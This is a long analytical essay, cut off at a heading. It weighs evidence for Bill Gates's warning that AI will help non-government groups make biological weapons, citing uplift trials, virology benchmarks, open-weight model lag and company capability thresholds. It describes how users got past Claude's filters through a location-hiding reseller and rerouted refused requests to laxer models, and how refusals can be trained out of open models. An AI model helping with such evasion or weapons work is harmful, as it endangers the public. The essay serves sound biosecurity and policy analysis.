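Both warnings concern a rare event that could do enormous harm, and in both Gates complains that nobody has built a system to deal with it. In 2015 he said the world lacked a standing system for responding to epidemics. In September 2026, Osmonbekov reported, he said governments lack the kind of technical expertise they once built up around nuclear weapons, because private companies developed AI.

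Gates also sees preparation as cheap insurance against both natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, and he pointed out in his Munich script that much of the preparation is the same. But his main proposal for AI, compulsory monitoring of models, was not on the 2015 list and has its own drawbacks. According to Constantin, Gates himself complained to Ezra Klein that Anthropic had made the safety filters on its strongest models too strict, so people asking about cancer end up with a weaker model.

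The biggest difference is intent. Natural outbreaks recur without anyone intending them, and their record is long enough that Marani's team could estimate their frequency from 395 epidemics. An attack requires people who want to cause mass death, can do it with a disease, and choose disease over a bomb or a gun.

Few people meet all of those conditions. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that hardly any of the people who know how to make a biological weapon would like to use one. The fear is that AI could give would-be attackers the skills they lack. The danger would then be limited mainly by how many people want such a weapon, which nobody knows.

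The number of groups that would want to start an outbreak may be small. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and would risk losing that support by killing indiscriminately. A contagious disease would be an especially bad choice for them because it could infect their own supporters. This reasoning applies much less to a doomsday cult or an embittered loner.

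### Three attacks

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars in a nearby town with salmonella to keep voters at home and win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody, and the group gave up the plan before the vote. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers. The real cause became known a year later, after the commune's leaders quarreled, so other small attacks may be recorded as ordinary food poisoning.

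Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the more worrying case because it did want to kill on a huge scale. It had trained scientists and a lot of money. *Bioweapons*, an unsigned wiki page, puts its budget at $1 billion, though that is closer to the higher estimates of its total assets. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it is not known to have killed anyone with either. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain. The cult then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

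Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start weapons programmes quickly but distorted how its members developed and judged those programmes. An AI adviser might have caught some of the scientific mistakes, but it seems less likely to have fixed the problems with the leadership.

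In the third attack, in autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins was one of the rare people Karnofsky describes who have both the skill and the intent.

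The biological attacks in these three cases killed five people in total, all of them in the case where the suspect had spent years working with the agent in a government laboratory. None of them involved a disease that could have caused a pandemic. (Aum members travelled to Zaire in 1992, apparently in the hope of finding Ebola, but there is no good evidence that they obtained any.)

This record is reassuring about the past but too short to support much of a forecast, because only a handful of groups tried, and they used the tools of their time. Whether the next group would also fail depends on why these groups failed.

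### Whether instructions can replace experience

The leading explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) traces the argument to the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished knowledge that people could write down but haven't, knowledge in the body, like a surgeon's touch, and knowledge that only a community holds. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied his scheme to biological weapons in 2013. In 2014, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argued that a shortage of such knowledge had held those programmes back.

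Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute in Russia that designed it sent extensive written protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it. A team of the original designers had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of testing. The whole job took five years, even with a superpower's resources and the designers' instructions.

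Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a terrorist group would face greater difficulties. It usually starts with little relevant expertise, and the need to hide makes it harder for members to learn by working openly alongside others. It also needs different skills at each stage. She stresses that an agent still has to be turned into a weapon, whoever or whatever designed it, and Gates's January sentence is only about design.

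She also notes that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s, including synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Gates made one in 2017, when he said that "the new biology" had put bioterrorism within reach of non-state groups.

The Soviet comparison is limited because the Stepnogorsk factory was meant to produce a military weapon in quantity, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Someone trying to start an epidemic would face a different problem, and parts of it might be easier. Earlier false alarms also do not prove that the latest warning is false.

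Several recent works argue that AI can supply some of the missing coaching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose models can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'" and help users troubleshoot in real time by video and audio. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects models to substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. This is most plausible for knowledge that people could write down but haven't, and least plausible for what a team learns by working together.

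Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the tacit-knowledge argument most directly, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. One of their examples is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb in 2011. His case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself more than experts expect. But explosives are not living organisms, which can die or change during the work. The case also shows that attackers have simpler weapons, since the bomb killed eight people and Breivik shot 69 dead the same afternoon.

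Ouagrham-Gormley's best answer, reported in *Bio hazards* (2026), is that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the help is wrong. *Bio hazards* adds that the first randomised laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. Her answer is much weaker for people who already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a London think-tank, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

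So the tacit-knowledge argument is a strong reason to doubt that an untrained person working alone with a chatbot could carry out a biological attack. But Gates's phrase "a non-government group" also covers a group like Aum Shinrikyo, with a few trained biologists, plenty of money and years to spend, and the argument is much less reassuring about that case.

### Warnings that attackers can hear

Exaggerating the danger of a natural pandemic in his 2015 TED talk would not have made one more likely. At worst, Gates would have wasted money and lost credibility. A warning about terrorism can also reach terrorists, so it might make an attack more likely.

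The best-known example comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought a computer in Kabul that the group's leaders had used. Its files included an April 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later succeeded Osama bin Laden, discussed chemical and biological weapons. Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of the weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern in public about how easy they were to make.

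He did not say which warnings he meant, but there had been many. In 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city. Al-Qaeda later recruited at least two people with scientific training and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. The American-led invasion ended the work in 2001, and no evidence has emerged that the group had a usable weapon.

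This is one memo, and Zawahiri may have enjoyed blaming his enemies for the idea. Still, it suggests that the wording of a warning matters, because the claim that these weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Gates's September statement that the ability to help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today" is closer to that claim than his January sentence is, and if Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it is also less accurate. But anyone looking for a weapon has by now heard that AI might help, so one more speech by Gates probably adds little.

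Warnings can also hinder attackers. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit has led secret programmes, including Aum's, to pause work, move equipment and sometimes destroy documents and stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging to biological work. A warning that makes the police more watchful or AI companies more careful could therefore prevent the attack it describes.

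That makes Gates's new warning harder to judge than his old one. If ten years pass without an attack, he may have been wrong, or people may have listened to him. Preparation can also make a pandemic warning hard to judge by stopping an outbreak early, but the outbreak will usually still leave traces that scientists can study, while an abandoned plot may leave none.

### What Gates knows about the new subject

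Gates has two advantages as a judge of AI and disease. He has funded work on infections and vaccines for about 25 years, so he knows what a new pathogen could do. He also sees new AI systems early. Weise reports that OpenAI's leaders came to his house in 2022 to demonstrate what would soon become ChatGPT.

That demonstration happened to involve biology. Gates has written that he challenged the company to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students, and that the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. The result was impressive in 2022, but the exam tested book knowledge, which nobody in the tacit-knowledge dispute doubts AI has plenty of.

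Gates also hears what AI industry leaders say in private. He told GeekWire that all the leaders he knows, "which is basically everybody but Elon", are worried. Outsiders can't check this, and the worry he describes is about AI in general. Even if they all worry about bioterrorism, people who run AI companies are not experts on what terrorists want or can do in a laboratory.

Access hasn't always given Gates good judgment about AI, either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that Gates opposed the company's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. "You're going to burn this billion dollars," Gates warned, according to Windows Central. The mistake shows that he can badly misjudge AI, even in the industry he knows best. But because he underestimated the technology, it gives no reason to think that he habitually exaggerates what AI can do.

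Gates is not an expert in biosecurity or terrorism. He has talked about engineered disease since at least 2017 and has surely had good briefings, but he has never worked on weapons programmes or studied the groups that might want one. He is an intelligent reader of other people's work on these subjects, as he was on epidemics when he started.

### Which way his interests push

Gates told Weise that he is no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company, which is true but leaves out his investments. His August essay does acknowledge deep financial ties to the technology industry and says the profits will go to his foundation, CTV News reported. The foundation's trust had sold the last of its Microsoft shares by the end of March, according to MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026). But the investor site Parameter estimates that Gates personally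 still owns about 103 million Microsoft shares, worth nearly $43 billion.

Gates owns a lot of Microsoft stock, so he stands to lose money if fear of AI leads to strict regulation. Because he has a financial reason to play the danger down, his warning deserves slightly more trust.

The words "open source" are an exception. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells access to closed models, so it could gain from restrictions on powerful open models. Gates's holdings are a reason to look for independent evidence that open models are the problem, though not to doubt that he finds AI dangerous. In his favour, he told GeekWire that compulsory monitoring should cover commercial models as well as free ones.

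His foundation's interests could give him reasons both to play up the threat and to play it down. The foundation pays for vaccines and epidemic preparedness, and alarm about any outbreak helps attract money and attention to that work. It also wants AI to help make up for shortages of doctors and teachers in poor countries, and that effort would suffer if frightened governments restricted the technology too much. Neither interest seems strong enough to explain a claim as specific as the one in January.

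Gates's reputation also suffered badly in 2026 over his past association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he has called "a grave error in judgment". He dropped out of a keynote speech at an AI summit in India after the US Justice Department released emails that mentioned him, Fortune (2026) reported in February. In June he answered questions from a congressional committee for about six hours. He said he had never witnessed or known of Epstein's crimes, according to Michigan Public (2026), and GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing.

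Gates has something to gain from a grave public cause, because the more dramatic his warning is, the more it draws attention away from his ties to Epstein. This could have influenced the tone of his interviews in August and September. It is a poor explanation for the January sentence, which he published weeks before the emails came out, although his ties to Epstein had been public knowledge for years. Tech Brew reported that Gates accepts the affair may weaken his voice. It probably does affect how many people listen to him, but it doesn't change what a terrorist can do with an AI model.

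### Testing for borrowed trust

People often make the mistake of trusting someone on one question because he was right about another, as in "He was right about the pandemic, so he is probably right about bioterrorism". They can also apply an expert's endorsement too broadly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni as saying that Gates "has the diagnosis right". Etzioni's reasons were about jobs, taxes and new government agencies, but a reader could easily take the quote as an AI expert's support for the warning about biological weapons. People make the same mistake with distrust when they dismiss the warning because of Epstein.

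A simple test is to break the new claim into parts and ask what a person would have to know to judge each one. If the earlier success didn't require that knowledge, it isn't a reason to trust the person on that part.

| Part of the 2026 warning | What someone needs to know to judge it | Does Gates's 2015 record help? |
|---|---|---|
| A contagious agent, once released, could kill very large numbers | How epidemics spread | Yes |
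| Governments would respond badly | Public health systems | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| Open AI tools can help to design such an agent | AI and molecular biology | No; the talk did not mention AI |
| A small group could turn a design into a weapon | Laboratory practice and the history of weapons programmes | No |
| Some such group would want to, and would prefer it to simpler weapons | Terrorism | No |
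| The risk is greater than that of a natural pandemic | Both kinds of risk | Only for the natural side |

Gates's record helps most with the second row, on how governments would respond, but his January sentence about AI doesn't mention that. It helps least with the three rows on AI, weapons and terrorists, which are the new parts of his warning. The calculation that raised trust from 25% to 40% after one correct warning assumed that he judges both subjects equally well, so the increase for those three rows should be much smaller, perhaps zero.

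The last row is mixed. Gates's estimate for natural pandemics is close to what specialists say. His record provides no evidence about deliberate attacks, so a reader has to look at how much AI models help people who try to use them in biology.

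## Weighing the direct evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons

AI models contain enough biological knowledge to be useful to an attacker, and they help people a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. The evidence that they help untrained people in a laboratory is much weaker, because the one large trial found no significant benefit overall. Open-weight models are probably less than a year behind the closed models that worry AI companies most. No non-government group is publicly known to have used an AI model to develop a biological weapon.

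Gates's January sentence combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Plans on paper and test scores

The first experiments asked people to plan an attack on paper. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one in January 2024. Twelve teams of three played attackers for up to seven weeks. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Specialists judged that none of the plans could work, and the teams with a chatbot did not score significantly better than those without.

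OpenAI reported a similar test of GPT-4 that month, with 50 biologists and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. Both studies are now out of date because they tested models from 2023. RAND's chatbots also refused some of the teams' requests.

By 2025 models had become much better at practical questions. That April the non-profit SecureBio and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems that come up in virology labs. Virologists who could search the internet correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 44%, outscoring 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

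Scores have risen since, but the latest models' scores are close together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report from September, gives that model 58% on an updated version of the test, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, two other recent Claude models. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models had become better than biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. Leading models also match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that need both biology and programming.

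A high score is not the same as uplift, which is how much better someone does with AI than with the other resources they would have had:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without it

The virology test measures how well a model answers questions that experts have written in their own vocabulary, not either of these rates. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Even a model that answers every question correctly gives the novice no extra help if a search engine would have given the same answers.

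The most common mistake in this debate is confusing AI's own performance with uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance. For example, someone reads that AI outperforms 94% of virologists and concludes that it can turn a beginner into a virologist. To measure uplift, a study needs a control group, so that it can compare people who had AI with similar people who did not.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an experiment with a control group in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. But the novices did worse than the models did on their own, so they didn't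 make full use of the information the models could provide.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to a laboratory. Most of the team work at Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

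The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, working in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The virus in the trial was harmless. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written instructions. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each came from.

Only nine people finished the three core tasks: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was therefore:

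5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

That suggests AI made people slightly less likely to succeed, but so few succeeded that the 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who forecast 27% with AI and 12% without. All of them expected novices to succeed more often, and AI to help more, than the trial found. Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

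There were signs of a moderate effect. At keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

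In the participants' experience, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work but often made mistakes when a task required exact DNA sequences and matching materials. People who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

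The trial was in some ways easier than making a real weapon. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one project. But it was harder in other ways, because a determined group would study at home, which the rules barred, and would upload pictures to a model, which 40% of the AI group never did.

### Newer models and trained people

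The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Better models wouldn't necessarily help novices more. The 2025 models already outscored most virologists on tests of virology knowledge, and nearly all the novices still failed, so slightly higher scores might change little.

The better reason to expect a different result is that models have improved at working out the right DNA sequence, the step that went wrong. This is partly a programming problem, and *ABC-Bench* consists of such problems. One OpenAI model from 2025 wrote a procedure that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. Newer models may remove some of the obstacles that stopped the novices without improving their manual skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

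AI may help trained biologists more than novices, but nobody seems to have run a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists. The evidence about them comes from planning exercises, mostly at AI companies.

The best of these is a controlled test that Anthropic ran in spring 2026. Biologists with doctorates who had AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, lists weaknesses in Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was assessing at the time. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

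The evidence had changed only a little by September. Anthropic asked specialists in biological defence and virology to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which indicates that the model saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Of the three chemists, one gave it 0 and the other two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. With so few raters, one more could change the result.

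Anthropic also describes a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each helped by an AI specialist, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three did not, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

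This result is worrying because a terrorist group is more likely to have a general biologist than a leading specialist. But the exercise had no team without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI helped. The participants' belief that they needed the model is weak evidence too, since people in the Active Site trial who had no AI also came to think it would have helped them.

The specialists found that Mythos 5.1 tended to produce optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Only users who knew enough to object caught the errors, and the rest carried them forward. This flaw matters especially for amateurs, and it supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that people who need a model's help won't know when the help is wrong.

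### Whether open-weight models can do it

Almost all the evidence so far concerns closed models, while Gates's January sentence is about "open source AI tools". Direct tests of open-weight models in biology are scarce, and the most useful ones are old. Brent and McKelvey, who reject the tacit-knowledge argument, included Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in their 2025 study and judged that it could accurately guide a user through making a known human virus. However, they assessed the model's answers rather than anyone's laboratory work, and the Active Site trial later showed that the two can differ greatly.

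OpenAI ran a more demanding test in August 2025, before it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. It retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. The copy still did worse than o3, the closed model that had beaten most virologists, and was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models. The result was reassuring at the time, but gpt-oss is now well behind newer models.

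The usual alternative is to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and infer the open-weight models' abilities from that gap. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international panel of experts, puts the lag at less than a year.

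Given a lag of three to eight months, the best open-weight models when Gates published his sentence in January would have been about as good as closed models from between May and October 2025. Most of the models in the Active Site trial came from around the start of that period. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what a novice could have done with an open-weight model in January, though it is out of date for today's closed models.

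For December 2026, the same arithmetic gives closed models from April to September, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the models that made Anthropic noticeably more worried. Gates's January sentence may therefore have been premature when he wrote it but closer to the truth by the end of the year.

This inference is shaky, because the lag is an average over many subjects and biology may differ. Developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which would widen the lag in that subject. They can also narrow it by training on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale without permission. They include Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish open-weight models. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous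 biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, so outside confirmation of that finding would be valuable.

Developers' safety figures don't settle the question. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection says its new open-weight model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, which it calls the best rate among comparable open-weight models. But that rate applies to the model as released, and Gates's claim depends on what a model can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

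### Designing something new

Besides chatbots, an attacker could use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, instead of ordinary text. A scientist gives one a goal, such as a protein that sticks to a particular target, and it proposes molecules that might work. Researchers use these tools to develop drugs and vaccines. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that biosecurity researchers have recently expanded their attention from chatbots to include these tools.

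Gates's words "open source" and "design" fit biological AI tools better than chatbots. Academic groups build many of these tools and release them for free, often with the code as well as the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had excluded viruses that infect humans and animals from the model's training data. The designed viruses are also among the simplest known, so the result shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it could design one that spreads between people.

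The other result concerned the software that many makers of custom DNA use to check orders for anything dangerous. In October a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dozens of toxins and other harmful proteins, and that the software missed many of the altered versions. The software's developers quickly improved it, and it then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study did not demonstrate a new weapon, and nobody knows how many of the altered versions would have been harmful.

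Biological design tools used to need an expert operator, which limited who could misuse them. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that general-purpose AI agents can now run some of the design work by themselves, so a wider range of people could use the tools. Experts can also test far more designs than before. GovAI points out that the same agents have many legitimate uses.

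A proposed molecule is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, usually more than once. This takes the laboratory skill that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. A weapon that starts an epidemic would also need several properties at once, and no public work shows an AI tool producing them together.

Anthropic tested something close to what Gates describes by asking some of its own science fellows to use Mythos 5.1 to help design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model helped a great deal in choosing a target and refining an approach, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, with serious gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements. Both the experts and the less specialised testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design.

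### Who is trying

The best public evidence about real attempts comes from five cases in Anthropic's September report, which Gates cited in his letter to Congress. Anthropic says the cases involve people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Subject of the research | Link to a state | What Claude did | What the case leaves open |
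|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Planned for a military research institute, apparently with civilian scientists | Filters blocked the first request, for help with a grant application; Claude later edited research papers | Whether the aim was a vaccine, a weapon or basic science |
| Bird flu and how it adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution; no military link reported | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, on two of Anthropic's weakest models | Whether a government had any interest in the work |
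| The family of viruses that includes smallpox | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Whether anyone would use the findings to weaken a virus or to strengthen one |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and a tool for designing new ones | Whether it had any purpose beyond its stated one of finding medicines |
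| Redesigned toxins | A national research programme | Helped with the design and with progress reports | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague about the toxins |

None of the five cases involves a terrorist group. The people were working scientists, and four of the five cases have a clear link to a state. The cases support a worry about governments, but Gates's January sentence is not about governments. Even that worry is unproven, because the same research can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of imminent threats.

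Anthropic's concern is based partly on history. Thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so the people directing a project may intend to build weapons even if its scientists don't. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

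The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He may be right, but Anthropic itself does not make that claim. The word "blocked" in the headline is only partly accurate. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but its filters let through the smallpox-family application and most of the work on venoms and toxins.

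Faisal also makes a small error in describing Gates's letter, writing that the person redesigning toxins concealed "their identity". According to Anthropic, the researcher wanted to keep the identity of the toxins vague.

The chikungunya case does weaken the common assumption that closed models are safe because the company can cut people off. The scientists reached Claude through a service that hid their location. The service's operator was back within days of the ban and arranged for less strict models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Companies have real control over who uses their closed models, but people can get around it, so the difference between closed and open models is smaller than it seems.

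Anthropic's report also describes a case that may involve a non-state group, but the weapon was not biological. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic does not name the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the older pattern of violent people choosing simpler weapons than disease.

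The absence of a known terrorist case is weaker evidence than it seems. AI companies can't monitor downloaded models, so they wouldn't see an attempt of the kind Gates describes, and the September report could not have included one. The police might still notice such an attempt.

### Whether AI crossed a threshold in early 2026

Constantin reported that Gates claimed in September that AI had crossed "the bio threshold" early in the year and now lets small groups design new pathogens. AI companies publish thresholds for biology, but no crossing in the published assessments described here matches both his date and his description.

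Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI models' ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can do the work of the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Gates's comments about new pathogens are closest to CB-2.

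Anthropic was already applying the lower threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not shown that the model could help people make weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic calls this "a precautionary decision". OpenAI took a similar step two months later. According to the news site Tokenfeed, OpenAI now gives its "High" rating for biology, which means a model could help novices make known threats, even to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed.

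The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, around the time AI supposedly crossed the threshold Gates describes. The report says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It does not report that any model has crossed a threshold since. Failing to rule out this ability is a good reason for caution, but it falls far short of showing that the ability already exists, as Gates claims.

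Anthropic has judged each time that its model did not reach the higher threshold, CB-2, but it has become less confident. It decided in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview fell short. In June it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short.

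The closest match to Gates's claim is in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The first of them came out in April, so Gates, who follows the industry closely, might well describe that as crossing a threshold early in the year. But Anthropic was writing about significant risks in general, and it still judged that these models could not replace the rare experts needed for a new biological weapon.

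Even Anthropic's own wording is more confident in the summary of its September system card than in the body. In the summary, the company says it judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the body, it says that it treats such models that way to be conservative, and that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes. Readers of news reports could get quite different impressions depending on which part a journalist quotes.

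AI companies make firmer claims about cyberattacks, the other threshold Gates named. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states plainly that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Cyber capability is easier to test, because researchers can see whether a model breaks into a system but can't ethically run the equivalent test with a pathogen. So the companies' hedging about biology may reflect the difficulty of measurement as much as any weakness in the models.

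The companies also assess their own models. They could gain from making them seem either powerful or safe, and outsiders can't easily check either claim. Still, Gates's September claim goes further than anything in these assessments. The most cautious company says publicly that its best models might help a beginner make a known weapon but do not yet replace the experts needed to make a new one.

### A verdict on each part

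The evidence that AI can help people make biological weapons became stronger during 2026, while the evidence that a terrorist group wants to use it for biology hardly changed. This leaves Gates's January sentence about half supported, with stronger evidence for "design" than for "will use".

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help with the work | Yes | Models beat most virologists at practical questions, and biologists plan better with them than without |
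| It can help people without training | A lot on a computer; perhaps a little in a laboratory | Novices were about four times as accurate at computer tasks, but the laboratory trial found no clear gain |
| Open-weight models can do it | Probably, some months after closed ones | The lag is short, but there are few direct tests in biology |
| AI can design something new | Proteins and very simple viruses, yes; a working weapon, not shown | Designs still need skilled testing, and Anthropic's own attempts had serious gaps |
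| A non-government group is trying | No public evidence | The five known cases involve working scientists, though nobody can monitor downloaded models |

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the Active Site trial with a current open-weight model and a few trained biologists on each team. It would be the first published laboratory experiment to test the kind of group Gates seems to have in mind.

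## Comparing the risk with that of a natural pandemic, in numbers

By Gates's odds and the best recent surveys, a natural pandemic is still more likely than a large outbreak caused by people. His January ranking could still be right if "greater risk" means more expected deaths, but only if the average attack would kill several times as many people as the average natural pandemic. Some experts think an engineered disease could be that deadly. The most detailed public estimate of the death toll, which covers only lone attackers, is far lower.

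### Gates's odds of a natural pandemic

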